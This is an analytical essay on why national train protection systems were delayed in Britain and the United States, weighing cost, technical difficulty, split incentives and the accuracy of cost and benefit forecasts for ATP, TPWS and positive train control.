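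On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, two miles outside Paddington station, and 700 yards later hit a Great Western train head-on. Thirty-one people died and more than 350 were injured. A year earlier, after the Southall crash, Thames Trains had decided against fitting ATP between Paddington and Oxfordshire, calculating that it would save one life in twenty years. The Independent reported that the inquiry heard this described as a "cold, distasteful valuation of human life". John Hendy represented 148 of those involved, including 21 bereaved people. According to another report in The Independent, he argued that Thames could have paid the whole twenty-year cost out of two years' profits and still had more than £2 million left for dividends.

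Hendy's figures show that the company could afford ATP, not that ATP was worth buying. The crash does not prove that the forecast was wrong either, because an average of one death in twenty years is consistent with about a 3% chance of a single crash killing 31 people over that period and no other risk. But directors who read "one life" would not picture a crash like Ladbroke Grove, and might have decided differently if they had. Riddington and colleagues treat the way an analyst represents outcomes as a separate problem from choosing a value for life.

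### What the joint inquiry decided

John Uff, who led the Southall inquiry, and Lord Cullen, who led the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, jointly investigated train protection and reported in March 2001. They found little evidence of long-term planning for it. British Rail had taken from the 1950s to the 1980s to finish fitting the automatic warning system. Drivers still passed almost 600 red signals a year, although these caused fewer than one fatal accident every two years.

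They did not recommend reversing the 1995 decision. British Rail's ATP was by then old technology, and they advised against extending it significantly. They supported the cheaper Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) as a stopgap, despite serious reservations. TPWS would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash but not the one at Southall, and they expected it to make deaths from trains passing red signals about two-thirds less likely. It could stop a train travelling at 74 miles an hour within the standard 200 yards beyond a signal if the brakes were good enough, but about a third of the network allowed speeds above 75 miles an hour. For the long term, they wanted the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises trains continuously, fitted by 2010 to all trains running at more than 100 miles an hour.

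Uff and Cullen accepted that any such system would cost many times more than a cost-benefit analysis would support, but argued that the analysis should be one factor among several. They observed that ministers and their advisers regard some disasters, including rail crashes, as so abhorrent that the risk must be reduced whatever the cost. The inquiry left the government to decide whether the money would do more good elsewhere. According to Hansard, the government welcomed the report and promised to include its measures in a ten-year transport plan.

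The inquiry's findings suggest a narrower criticism than campaigners usually make. Rejecting ATP in 1995 was defensible. Taking until 2002 and 2003 to fit TPWS, the cheap substitute, was much less so, since ministers had rejected ATP partly because they expected a simpler system soon. The Ladbroke Grove crash happened during that delay, only a few months after Parliament's regulations requiring TPWS, which gave the railways until 2004 to fit it.

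### Whether the public values rail deaths more highly

Passengers cannot see the signals, choose the driver or get off. Evans thinks the traditional argument for preventing every preventable accident is flawed, but he agrees that it is particularly powerful when the victims are entirely innocent. Officials also know that people will blame them if they refuse to require a measure and a crash follows.

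If people felt strongly enough about this, surveys should show it. The British studies, all by Michael Jones-Lee, Graham Loomes and their colleagues, ended up putting the same value on preventing a rail death as a road death. In the latest, for the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, they concluded that this value should apply to everyone who had been acting responsibly, and recommended a value 60% lower for adults who had not, such as trespassers.

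The last result gives the argument from innocence some support, because people distinguish between victims who took a risk and victims who had no say. But a responsible driver killed by someone else's mistake is just as innocent as a train passenger, and survey respondents treat the two alike. The lower value for trespassers also doesn't change the priorities much. In the ten years to February 2016, 4,458 trespassers died on American railroads, compared with 75 passengers and 181 railroad workers. If each trespasser's death counted for 40% of a passenger's, trespasser deaths would still count for about seven times as much as all passenger and worker deaths combined.

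A defender of the inquiry could object that these surveys measure only what people would pay to make themselves slightly safer. They may miss people's anger at a company that knew of a danger, or their wish for a government that takes such dangers seriously. This is a reasonable objection, and a loss of public trust could do a railway real damage. But nobody has estimated these missing benefits at anywhere near the amount PTC would need to break even on safety grounds. Trust and everything else missing from the FRA's analysis would have to be worth about $12.5 billion over twenty years, more than eighteen times the benefits that the agency did count.

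### Costs estimated by those who would pay

Critics of the delay also distrust the figures. British Rail and Railtrack advised ministers on the cost of equipment that they would have had to install, and Thames Trains decided for itself how many lives ATP would save. All three had an obvious conflict of interest, but it did not necessarily make the estimates too high. A review for HSE of the industry's later work on European train control found that the work seriously overstated some effects and understated others, and Evans thinks British Rail's estimate for ATP was too low. Even if the FRA had put the cost of PTC at twice its true level, the true cost would still have been almost ten times the safety benefits.

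There is better evidence of failure in cases where a railroad or the FRA knew about a particular danger and could have reduced it without waiting for a national system:

- In the Bronx in 2013, a Metro-North commuter train entered a 30-mile-an-hour curve at 82, and four passengers died. Metro-North's signal system kept trains apart but did not enforce speed limits on curves. Amtrak's main north-eastern line and commuter railroads in New Jersey and Philadelphia already had systems that would have slowed the train. Afterwards the FRA ordered Metro-North to add speed control and, until it did, to post a second crew member at certain locations.
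- In Philadelphia in 2015, an Amtrak train took a 50-mile-an-hour curve at 106, and eight passengers died. Amtrak had left automatic train control off that stretch on the basis of a risk analysis.
- Near DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, an Amtrak train derailed on a curve where the limit fell from 79 miles an hour to 30, and three passengers died. The transit agency that owned the track had identified PTC as the protection for that curve, but it allowed service to begin before PTC was ready and without putting any other protection in place.

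The FRA shares the blame for DuPont. The train's design did not meet the 1999 crash standards, so Amtrak needed the agency's permission to use it. Amtrak's analyses showed that PTC would reduce the risk of death on the train's original route by 47%. The FRA gave permission in 2009 without requiring PTC, though it had the power to. It was equally slow with measures that did not involve signalling. In 2008 Congress told it to require railroads to adopt systematic programmes for finding and managing risks. The FRA published its rule for passenger railroads in 2016 and in June 2019 proposed postponing it for the seventh time. The NTSB called the agency's lack of urgency "unacceptable".

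Comparisons with other countries show that a national retrofit was possible, but they are less damaging to Britain than the coverage figures alone suggest. By 2009, ATP covered 99% of track in the Netherlands, 92% in Italy, 90% in Germany and 47% in France, but only 4% in Britain. Yet in the 2000s, collisions and derailments away from level crossings killed 4.4 people per billion train-kilometres in Britain, compared with 6.1 in the European Union as a whole and 10.6 in the United States. Many things affect those rates, including the mix of freight and passenger trains, but they suggest that a railway could be about as safe as its neighbours without buying the most complete form of protection.

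### How often investigators get their way

According to the official record, railways acted on most of what investigators recommended after the Ladbroke Grove crash, which makes the delay over train protection look less like part of a general pattern. The three inquiries made 200 recommendations, 28 of them about train protection. ORR (2021) counts all 200 as closed or addressed, all but two of them by 2005. Pam Warren, a survivor of the crash whom ORR commissioned to review progress, counted 179 as totally completed, or just under 90%. By contrast, Sir Anthony Hidden made 91 recommendations after the Clapham crash of 1988, and eleven years later The Independent reported that railways had still not carried out key ones, including ATP.

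Part of the difference between those two counts concerns train protection. Warren was not satisfied with four recommendations on fitting ETCS. Officials had closed the ETCS recommendations on the basis of the industry's plans at the time, but in 2021 ORR was still telling the industry that it needed a suitable plan for moving to the system. In its defence, ORR says TPWS had reduced the risk so much that installing ETCS purely for protection was no longer reasonably practicable. That may well be right, but it means a recommendation can count as closed even though the equipment is not on the trains.

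American figures are more informative about speed. In January 2021 the NTSB closed three PTC recommendations it had made to individual railroads after accidents in 1996, 2003 and 2005. The railroads complied fifteen to twenty-five years after the accidents, and only as a legal deadline expired. In 2019 the NTSB had 89 recommendations open with the FRA and 25 with Amtrak, but these backlogs do not give a rate of adoption without the number of recommendations issued and their dates. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch publishes the status of each recommendation separately. Its index lists recommendations to Network Rail from a September 2024 freight derailment at Audenshaw, Greater Manchester, as still awaiting a response.

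Even a complete set of rates would not show whether the delay was a failure. A new training leaflet and a national signalling system each count as one recommendation, and railways have good reason to do the leaflet first. They could reach a rate of 90% and still delay the most expensive tenth for decades. A low rate would not prove negligence either, because investigators do not have to show that their proposals are worth the money. If the FRA had answered R-70-20 in 1971 with a study concluding that train control was not feasible, it would have done what the NTSB asked without making any train safer.

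## The case that cost was not the main obstacle

The FRA did answer R-70-20 with research. Schanoes, in *Congratulations, NTSB!*, a 2020 column for the trade magazine Railway Age, quotes the FRA's 1972 reply that automatic train control did not appear possible "because of its costs and necessary extensive installation". The NTSB accepted the reply and closed the recommendation.

People who doubt that cost explains the delay think the second of the FRA's two reasons mattered more. Their best evidence is that after Congress ordered positive train control (PTC) in 2008, railroads could no longer refuse it because of the price, but the work still took twelve years.

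### The mandate and its extensions

Both houses of Congress had passed PTC bills before the Chatsworth crash. The House wanted the largest railroads to finish by the end of 2014, with two-year extensions where the extra time would produce a better system. The Senate wanted PTC only in limited circumstances and allowed until the end of 2018. The final Act set a deadline of 31 December 2015 and gave the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) no power to extend it. According to the FRA's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015), the agency published draft technical requirements nine months after the Act and final ones in January 2010, which left railroads just under six years to meet the deadline.

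In *Positive Train Control* (2013), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that only one of the four largest freight railroads, BNSF, expected to meet the deadline. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) found that 20 of 29 railroads expected to finish between one and five years late, and three could not give a date. The FRA could fine a railroad up to $25,000 per violation per day. Railroads warned Congress that they would probably have to stop traffic on major lines, Metro Magazine reported.

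Congress relented nine weeks before the deadline and extended it by three years, with up to two more for any railroad that had installed all its equipment and acquired its radio spectrum by the end of 2018. Almost every railroad needed the extra two years. In *Positive Train Control*, testimony to the Senate on GAO's behalf, Fleming (2019) reported that four railroads had finished by the end of 2018 and 36 had received extensions. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2020) found that the number of finished railroads was still four a year later. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020), which had no power to grant more time, announced completion two days before the final deadline.

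| Date | Progress | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | About a third of trackside units installed; under 1% of locomotives fully equipped | GAO |
| June 2015 | Large freight railroads: about half of trackside units installed; over half of locomotives at least partly equipped | Federal Railroad Administration |
| June 2018 | PTC operating on 66% of required freight route miles | Congressional Research Service |
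| March 2019 | 4 of 42 railroads finished; 38 of 227 links between railroads working | Fleming |
| December 2019 | 4 of 42 railroads finished | GAO |
| August 2020 | 65.5% of links between railroads working | Schanoes |
| December 2020 | PTC operating on all 57,536 required route miles | Federal Railroad Administration |

The last part of positive train control (PTC) to be completed was the links that let one railroad's locomotives use PTC on another railroad's track. By March 2019 railroads had installed nearly all their own equipment, but only 17% of the links worked. Counting only the railroads that had finished understates progress in 2019, because by the end of that year more than three-quarters of railroads had reached the last stages of testing.

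### Why the work took twelve years

Congress ordered railroads to install PTC before anyone could buy a working system. PTC needed more than 20 major components, including radios, locomotive computers and central servers. Some existed in an earlier form, but no supplier had designed them for PTC or tested them together. Railroads then had to install them on about 18,000 locomotives and at 38,000 places beside the track, and replace some 12,000 signals. Railroad representatives and other experts told GAO that PTC was the industry's biggest change since diesel locomotives replaced steam.

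When a locomotive crosses onto another railroad's line, it immediately needs data on the track ahead, including any temporary speed limit. The visiting railroad, called the tenant, cannot use PTC there until the track's owner, called the host, has equipped the line. The host must also decide which tenants need the equipment. One large freight railroad had 260 tenants and by May 2015 had identified four that would need it, with the rest still under review. Some small railroads told GAO that their hosts had given them little guidance on whether or when to start.

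PTC sends data by radio, and a railroad needs a licence for the frequencies. The seven largest freight railroads formed a company to buy licences together. Commuter railroads had to buy or lease theirs from existing holders. Some holders were using their frequencies and would not sell, others asked for terms the railroads thought unreasonable, and some licences were in litigation. In April 2015 more than half of commuter railroads still lacked the spectrum they needed. Railroads using different radios close together could also interfere with each other, as Amtrak and its freight tenants discovered between Boston and New Haven.

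The radios needed poles, and by 2013 freight railroads had put up about 10,000 of them without the legally required environmental and historic reviews, which include notifying Native American tribes. The Federal Communications Commission asked the railroads to stop while it worked out a quicker procedure. Railroads told GAO that this delayed them by at least a year. FRA officials had not anticipated the problem.

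**Back-office software.** In positive train control (PTC), a central server collects speed limits, track data and dispatchers' instructions and sends them to the locomotives. It has to work with each railroad's existing dispatching and crew systems, which all differ. In 2010 railroads expected the key components of PTC to be ready by 2012. In 2013 the large freight railroads expected the final version of the server in 2014, but it was still in testing in September 2015. Four of the five railroads that expected to equip their own track on time were not using the large freight railroads' system.

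Each railroad tested its components in a laboratory, then on the track, and then on trains in regular service, and repeated much of this for every link with another railroad. Results outside the laboratory did not always match those inside it, and correcting one part could require retesting others. Engineers found two faults in the locomotive software serious enough to halt trials on trains in regular service, and one small railroad reported thousands of defects. A commuter railroad with a single track could install equipment only on Sundays and for four hours a night.

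Finally, the FRA had to certify each system on the basis of a safety plan that could exceed 5,000 pages. In 2013 the agency had ten PTC specialists and a supervisor for this work, and it took about seven months to review the first plan. By July 2015 it had received only three of the 38 plans it needed, so at that point its reviews were not delaying most railroads.

Testing was slow, but skipping it would have been dangerous. The Congressional Research Service reports that a railway in China had not tested its train control system enough before a 2011 collision that killed 40 passengers.

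In GAO's 2015 interviews, 22 of the 29 railroads named integration and field testing as an actual or possible cause of delay, 21 named the development of components, and 19 named making systems work together. None of the four largest freight railroads named funding, but five of the 13 commuter railroads and about half of the smaller freight railroads installing PTC did.

These answers need some caution because 27 of the 29 railroads wanted a later deadline, and Congress was more likely to excuse a delay blamed on software than one blamed on a cost it had already decided to impose. But the missing server and the halt to pole construction were real, and several railroads said their schedules would be the same whether or not Congress moved the deadline.

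### Three crashes while the work continued

Thirteen people died in three crashes on lines where PTC was unfinished. Eight were passengers on the Amtrak train that derailed in Philadelphia in May 2015. Radio calls about projectiles hitting a nearby train had distracted the engineer, who probably thought his train was already past the curve. Lawmakers had been moving to extend the PTC deadline, and the crash delayed the extension for several months.

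The DuPont derailment in December 2017 killed three passengers and injured 57 others. Seven weeks later, at Cayce, South Carolina, a switch in the wrong position sent an Amtrak train into a parked freight train, killing the Amtrak engineer and conductor. CSX, which owned the track, had turned off the signals there to install equipment for PTC, so the retrofit had temporarily made the line more dangerous.

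In 2018 the NTSB said it had investigated 22 accidents since the 2008 Act that PTC could have prevented. Unlike the Philadelphia accident, those at DuPont and Cayce happened after the original deadline, so their five deaths are among the harms of extending it. Refusing to extend the deadline would not necessarily have saved those lives, because the equipment would still not have been ready. Railroads would have had to break the law or stop running trains, which would have led some passengers to drive instead.

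### When one company pays and another benefits

Before 2008, divided ownership gave railroads a reason not to start installing PTC. Suppose a commuter railroad runs 40 locomotives on 100 miles of track owned by a freight railroad, which runs 300 locomotives there. The Congressional Research Service puts PTC equipment at about $55,000 per locomotive and $50,000 per mile of new track. At those prices, equipping the commuter railroad's locomotives would cost $2.2 million, the track $5 million and the freight locomotives $16.5 million.

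The commuter railroad's $2.2 million would not make anyone safer on its own, because its equipment does nothing on unequipped track. If somebody also pays to equip the track, PTC will stop a commuter train from passing a red signal, but a freight train can still pass one and hit it. Full protection costs $23.7 million, and the commuter railroad controls less than a tenth of that spending. The freight railroad controls the rest, but many of the people protected are another company's passengers, a problem economists call a split incentive.

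Disputes of this kind continued after the mandate. Two small railroads argued that Amtrak should pay for PTC on their track, since only Amtrak's trains made it necessary. The freight railroads' association objected to giving each railroad its own deadline, partly because the first to finish could lose capacity if its new system broke down and slowed trains, while its competitors ran normally.

Amtrak's experience supports this explanation. It owns most of the line between Washington and Boston. In 1998 the FRA told it to install a new train control system on parts of that line, and that system became the most widely used form of PTC in the country before the mandate took effect. But Amtrak was also preparing the line for faster trains, so it had another reason to act.

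Split incentives cannot explain the whole delay. They matter most when a measure is worth its total cost but no single company gains enough to pay for it. On the FRA's figures, the safety benefits of PTC were about a twentieth of its costs, so even a single company that owned all the track and locomotives in the United States would have had a financial reason to refuse to install it.

### Britain's move to the European system

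Britain has split incentives too. When a driver passes a red signal, most of the risk belongs to the train company, but Network Rail, which owns the track, has to provide much of the equipment that would reduce it. RSSB's *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), a plan from the rail industry's safety body, calls for the companies to agree on how to share this responsibility.

The long-term solution is still the European Train Control System (ETCS), which Uff and Cullen had wanted on the fastest trains by 2010. It operates only on limited parts of the main-line network. RSSB describes a plan that will take at least thirty years, does not cover the whole network and is "not fully funded". Until then, most lines will depend on the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which is fitted across about 40% of the network, mainly at the most dangerous places. RSSB credits TPWS with reducing the risk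 from passed signals, excessive speed and collisions with buffers by 60%. Drivers still passed 288 red signals in the year to March 2024, and 71 of those incidents were potentially significant or severe.

The pace of ETCS installation depends mainly on when existing signalling wears out. Signalling lasts 30 to 40 years, and Network Rail generally plans to install ETCS when it replaces old equipment. This avoids scrapping signals that still work, but replacing worn-out signals with the older type can postpone ETCS on that line for another generation. Trains present a similar problem because, although new ones must have ETCS equipment, fitting it to old ones is often complicated and expensive.

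RSSB's strategy proposes improving existing protection, especially against excessive speed, while the industry waits for ETCS. It schedules data collection, risk assessment and decisions about what is reasonably practicable for 2025 and 2026. The industry will therefore still be studying what to install twenty-five years after Uff and Cullen reported, and installation is due to start in 2027 or 2028.

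Cost explains more of this delay than technical difficulty does. ETCS already works in Britain and elsewhere, and the reason for waiting until old signalling wears out is to save money. RSSB doubts that conventional cost-benefit analysis can make a convincing case for preventing rare but severe accidents. It argues that analysts usually assess one part of the railway at a time and miss a system's benefits to the whole network, such as allowing more trains to run.

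### What earlier spending could have bought

Defenders of the cost explanation can point out that the technical problems of 2015 resulted partly from not spending money in 1995. Few companies had become suppliers because there had been few customers, and in 2015 only two were developing the central server and two the main locomotive computer. One commuter railroad said that some of its costs for expertise and equipment had tripled, and a smaller railroad could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large freight railroad intervened. With more money, the FRA could have hired more specialists and commuter railroads could have offered more for spectrum.

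The railroads also had a long time to learn. From 1987 to 1993 Burlington Northern, which later became part of BNSF, successfully tested a system called ARES on 250 miles of track in northern Minnesota. GAO says the system was not extended because of its cost and lack of technical maturity. Schanoes, a former operations manager at Metro-North, writes that the reason had nothing to do with reliability or safety. BNSF and Union Pacific tried again in 1994 and stopped for the same two reasons GAO gives for ARES.

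BNSF returned to the problem in 2003, five years before the mandate, and its managers cited that head start as one reason it was on schedule in 2013. By July 2015 it had fully equipped 2,389 of its 6,000 locomotives. Union Pacific, a company of similar size, had fully equipped none of its 6,532, and Norfolk Southern none of its 3,400.

Public money seems to have helped as well. Three of the four commuter railroads that expected to equip their own track and trains by the end of 2015 had received state or federal funds for the work. Elsewhere, some managers thought repairing bridges was more urgent than PTC. For fiscal years 2011 to 2015, the FRA asked Congress for about $5.2 billion for PTC, most of it in one year, and Congress provided $42 million. By 2015, the FRA had found about $650 million in grants, largely from other programmes.

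This reply is more convincing about when the work started than about how long it took. ARES worked only on lines with signals, and Burlington Northern did not have to make it work with every other railroad's equipment. Amtrak first demonstrated its Michigan system in 1996 and did not put it into service until 2001, although it was equipping only one line. Even BNSF depended on other railroads, however much it spent. In 2018 the FRA expected it to finish installing its own equipment by the end of the year but still to need an extension, because other railroads that used its track would not be ready.

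Cost therefore seems to better explain the fifteen years between the end of ARES and the 2008 Act, while technical difficulty and divided responsibility better explain most of the twelve years that followed. If Congress had ordered PTC in 1993, when the technology was less advanced, the work might well have taken longer than twelve years, but railroads could still have finished long before 2020.

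### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Burlington Northern's internal papers would be the most direct evidence of whether cost stopped ARES. Cost stopped it if managers believed the system was ready for the whole railroad but would not earn back its price. But if engineers listed problems they did not know how to solve, a larger budget might only have paid for more years of development.

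Researchers could also compare railroads after 2008, checking each one's completion date against how much money it had, how early it started and how many other railroads it had to work with. If coordination was the main obstacle, well-funded railroads with many partners should have finished later than poorer ones with few. The $967 million federal loan for New York's two big commuter railroads in May 2015 allows a narrower test. If they then progressed no faster than similar railroads without such a loan, lack of money was probably not holding them back.

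When British Rail tested automatic train protection (ATP), it owned both the track and the trains, so it had no split incentive. It also faced fewer technical unknowns than the American railroads did in 2008. Ministers still rejected a national system because of the cost.

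## How accurate the forecasts of cost and benefit were

British ministers in 1995 and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) in 2010 had to rely on forecasts to judge national train protection because nobody had installed it yet. Their critics also relied on forecasts, expecting it to prevent more deaths or to become cheaper. Many of these forecasts can now be checked, and the largest error was in the price of positive train control (PTC).

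### The rising price of PTC

In 2003 Congress told the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to update its analysis of positive train control (PTC) and to include savings for railroads and their customers. The FRA's *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control* (2004) priced two hypothetical systems. PTC A was a simple system laid over a railroad's existing signals and rules, and the FRA assumed it would prevent 85% of the accidents PTC is meant to stop. PTC B would replace the existing way of controlling trains and prevent 98%. The consultancy Zeta-Tech collected prices from suppliers and railroads.

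| Estimate | Cost to buy and install | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FRA's advisory committee, 1999 | $0.55bn to $3.64bn (2003 dollars) | About 100,000 route miles |
| FRA, 2004, PTC A | $1.2bn to $2.2bn | About 100,000 route miles |
| FRA, 2004, PTC B | $2.0bn to $3.7bn | About 100,000 route miles |
| FRA, 2010 | $5.5bn | The mandate, then about 70,000 miles |
| Railroads' own plans, 2015 | Over $12.5bn | The mandate, without the smaller freight railroads |
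| FRA, as reported in 2018 | About $14bn | The mandate, by then about 60,000 miles |

The Congressional Research Service also cites a 2009 FRA estimate of more than $10 billion and describes it as capital cost, which makes the agency's forecast look more accurate than it was. That total of about $10 billion includes $5.5 billion for buying and installing the equipment, and the rest is twenty years of discounted maintenance costs.

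Commuter railroads account for part of the growth since 2004, because that year's study covered freight railroads. In 2015 the large freight railroads expected to spend $9 billion and the commuter railroads more than $3.5 billion, according to GAO figures that Ellig and Horney cite. Over roughly 60,000 miles, the freight spending comes to $150,000 a mile, while the top of the FRA's 2004 range was about $37,000 a mile. After inflation, the freight railroads' expected cost was still about three times the highest forecast. CSX and Union Pacific together expected to spend $5.3 billion, more than the FRA had forecast for the whole freight network.

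The 2004 study left out the cost of a communications network. PTC depends on sending digital data quickly between trains, track and control centre. The FRA called the capacity to do this "critical for the success of PTC" but did not examine it, and warned only that railroads might face additional costs if they had to rely partly on a commercial service. The railroads later had to find radio spectrum and put up thousands of poles.

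Software was the other large gap. Zeta-Tech estimated that developing the system and equipping central offices would cost $100 million to $500 million, and called this the greatest unknown until someone ran PTC on a large scale. Some reviewers thought the estimate was too high, but the FRA kept it because the technical risk was substantial. The FRA added that railroads could save a lot by developing one system together, but it saw no way to get them to do so.

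Equipment prices rose too, but they explain less of the difference. In 2004 the FRA expected equipping a locomotive for PTC B to cost $20,000 to $35,000, and the later price was about $55,000. At that price, and at $50,000 a mile for track, equipping 18,000 locomotives and 60,000 miles would cost about $4 billion, less than half of what the large freight railroads expected to spend.

The FRA had also warned that its estimates might be too low if Congress made PTC compulsory, since railroads would then have to buy it at whatever price suppliers asked.

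The price of locomotive equipment was a poor guide to the price of a working national PTC system. In 1999 the advisory committee estimated the cost per locomotive at $40,000 to $75,000. In 2004 the director of a joint industry project told the FRA that he was finding equipment for $25,000. An official looking at those prices had good reason to expect that waiting would make PTC cheaper.

The forecast of how long the work would take was more accurate, though still optimistic. Zeta-Tech assumed that the work would take five years and that benefits would start almost at once. The FRA rejected this and allowed about three years to arrange funding and contracts, then at least five more to install the system. Railroads finished the work twelve years after the mandate.

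The overrun strengthens the case that PTC was not worth its cost. If $14 billion replaces $5.5 billion in the FRA's 2010 analysis and nothing else changes, the benefit-cost ratio falls from 0.05 to about 0.03. The true drop is probably smaller, because some of the money bought new signals that railroads would have needed eventually.

### The business benefits

Safety was not the main benefit in the 2004 study. The FRA estimated that PTC B would prevent accidents costing $40 million to $96 million a year. Its researchers had tried to project the trend in accident costs, but their model explained only about a tenth of the variation, so the agency used the historical average plus or minus one standard deviation. The FRA's later estimate of about $65 million a year falls within that range.

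The benefits to business were expected to be far larger. The consultants Resor, Smith and Patel (2004) estimated them at $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year, against a one-time cost of $2.3 billion to $4.4 billion. Three items made up nearly all of the estimated benefit.

The first saving came from track that railroads would not have to build. Conventional signals divide a line into fixed sections, each long enough for the heaviest train to stop. A system that continuously tracks every train can instead leave only the distance the following train needs to stop, so more trains fit on the line. The consultants identified about 8,400 miles already at or above capacity, where a railroad would otherwise need another track at about $1 million a mile. They spread that cost over eighty years at 7% interest, added maintenance, and estimated a saving of $1.1 billion a year.

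Faster journeys would save another $0.4 billion to $1.0 billion, because railroads and their customers could carry the same freight with fewer cars and locomotives. The rest would come mainly from more reliable deliveries, which would let customers keep less stock in reserve. The consultants estimated this saving in three ways and got results from about $0.4 billion to $1.4 billion. Fuel savings, remote diagnosis of locomotive faults and electronic work orders together would add at most about $200 million.

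The railroads denied most of the claimed benefits of positive train control (PTC). The Association of American Railroads argued that software that braked conservatively could slow trains and reduce capacity, and that much of the delay to freight happens in yards, where PTC would not help. Several railroads already had some of the other improvements without PTC. The association also argued that the railroads would already have installed PTC if the benefits were real.

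Railroads could have been right to refuse positive train control (PTC) even if the consultants were right about its total value. The consultants estimated a return of between 44% and 160% by comparing everyone's benefits with the railroads' costs. The Federal Railroad Administration assumed that competition would force railroads to pass on about 80% of any productivity gain to their customers, as it had in the past. It also cut the consultants' capacity estimate by 60%, because a railroad could get much of the same capacity from long passing sidings. On these assumptions, railroads would spend $2.0 billion to $3.7 billion on PTC B and keep $25 million to $202 million a year, a return of about 10% at best. They normally wanted about 20% from a voluntary investment.

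Experience since 2020 has not settled the dispute, because railroads did not build the system the consultants had valued. According to the Congressional Research Service, most installed an overlay that reports a train's position only when it passes trackside equipment, rather than continuously. A more advanced version would have offered greater capacity and fuel savings, but in 2018 no American railroad was installing it, because of its cost and the difficulty of meeting the deadline. The FRA had predicted something like this in 2004, when it wrote that railroads were extremely unlikely to respond to a mandate by changing their operations for their customers' benefit. The business benefits were always uncertain, and requiring PTC by a fixed date made them less likely.

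### Accidents prevented since 2020

When railroads finished installing positive train control (PTC), Robert Sumwalt, the chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, said the agency would "silently mark our success with every train crash prevented". Published accident figures do not show how many crashes PTC has prevented. *Greener Rail Safety Opportunities for Progress* credits PTC with helping to improve safety and reports that the American train accident rate has fallen by 31% since 2005 and by 13% since 2023. But that rate includes accidents that PTC cannot prevent, such as derailments on broken track. PTC was also running on every required mile by 2023, so its introduction cannot explain the fall since then.

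A better test would compare the number of PTC-preventable accidents before and after lines were equipped. In the ten years after the 2008 Act, the NTSB investigated 22 accidents that PTC could have prevented, about two a year. If it found none on equipped lines over the next five years, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Researchers would also have to count accidents where PTC was switched off or failed. They could also examine the occasions when PTC braked a train, though many of those trains would have stopped safely anyway.

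Even if an evaluation found that positive train control (PTC) worked perfectly, the comparison of costs and benefits would not change much, because the Federal Railroad Administration's benefit estimates already assume that PTC works well. An evaluation could raise those estimates substantially only if it showed that the accidents prevented would have been much worse than past ones.

### Britain's forecasts for ATP and TPWS

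British Rail's 1994 appraisal of automatic train protection (ATP) implied that the equipment would prevent roughly three deaths a year, counting each injury as a fraction of a death. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists every fatal collision and derailment since 1967 and marks those that ATP would have prevented. From 1980 to 1994, these preventable accidents killed 26 people. With an allowance for injuries, the toll was equivalent to about 2.6 deaths a year, so the forecast was reasonable when British Rail made it.

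The forecast was too low for the years that followed. Between 1995 and 2002, three preventable accidents killed 39 people, 31 of them at Ladbroke Grove. With the same allowance for injuries, that is more than seven deaths a year. British Rail had recognized this weakness in its 1994 report, quoted by Riddington and colleagues. It noted that the deadliest preventable accident on record had killed seven people, that one ten times worse was easy to imagine, and that nobody had a ready way to quantify that possibility. Yet doubling all the benefits would have raised the benefit-cost ratio for ATP only from 0.12 to 0.24.

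Riddington and colleagues tried to include such disasters by simulation. For the line between Paddington and Didcot, they drew a random number of accidents for each of 25 years and a random death toll for each accident, and repeated this 1,000 times. ATP was worth its cost in more than half of the trials. This is the strongest quantitative result in its favour, but it covers one busy, fast line and depends more on the inputs than on the method. Simulation shows how widely results can vary but does not change their average. Because rare disasters pull that average up, a measure that is worth its cost in most trials would almost certainly pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis that used the same accident rates and value for preventing a death. Riddington and colleagues argued for a value of about £3.2 million, while Railtrack had suggested £1.34 million.

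In 1999 Railtrack expected the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) to prevent about 65% of accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at about 20% of the cost of Automatic Train Protection (ATP).

The safety half of that forecast has held up well. Evans records no fatal accident preventable by ATP in the twenty years after Ladbroke Grove. If such accidents had continued at the rate of 1992 to 2001, about eight would have happened between 2004 and 2019. But British railways were also becoming safer in other ways, and fatal collisions and derailments of all kinds per train-kilometre fell by an average of 7.4% a year from 1967 to 2019. If that trend is applied, about three accidents would be expected without TPWS, and about one with a system that prevents two-thirds of them. The absence of any is therefore consistent with Railtrack's forecast, but is not enough to determine whether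 TPWS prevents 65% or 90% of such accidents.

Other figures are higher but measure different things. Network Rail (2003) reported that the most severe incidents of trains passing red signals had fallen by 80% since the installation programme began. *Chiltern Route Train Protection* puts the fall in risk from passed signals across the network at 90%, but attributes this to other measures as well as TPWS. Evans estimated that in 2003 TPWS reduced expected deaths in collisions and derailments from 4.1 a year to 2.5. His estimate of expected deaths fell further, to 0.7 a year by 2019. Accidents that train protection cannot prevent also became much rarer, so he calls TPWS a major contributor to the improvement, "though far from the only" one. PACTS, a British transport safety group, describes a similar pattern across Europe, where the mix of accident causes has stayed about the same while the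 total has fallen.

More recent evidence is mostly reassuring. Rail Engineer's *TPWS a retrospective*, written twenty years after installation, still lists Ladbroke Grove as the last fatal accident of this kind, but RSSB's *Train operations* reports that the number of signals passed at danger rose over the three years to March 2024. In October 2024 two passenger trains collided at Talerddig in Wales, killing one passenger. According to RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25*, the line already had the European Train Control System and the rails were slippery. Even the more expensive system would not have prevented every collision, because automatic braking still depends on the wheels gripping the rails.

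Railtrack's forecast that TPWS would cost a fifth as much as ATP is harder to defend than its forecast of the benefit. Network Rail finished the work on time and within its budget, but Evans's earlier comparison puts the cost of TPWS at £550 million. British Rail had estimated £759 million for ATP, or more than £900 million at 2002 prices, so TPWS cost more than half as much as that estimate. The forecast would be right only if the true cost of ATP was about £2.75 billion. That is possible, given how inaccurate the American estimates were, but nobody installed ATP nationally, so its true cost is unknown.

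The inquiry also underestimated how long Britain would need TPWS. ORR (2025) says the inquiry envisaged using it for no more than ten years, but most lines still depended on it after twenty.

### A cheaper design for aircraft fuel tanks

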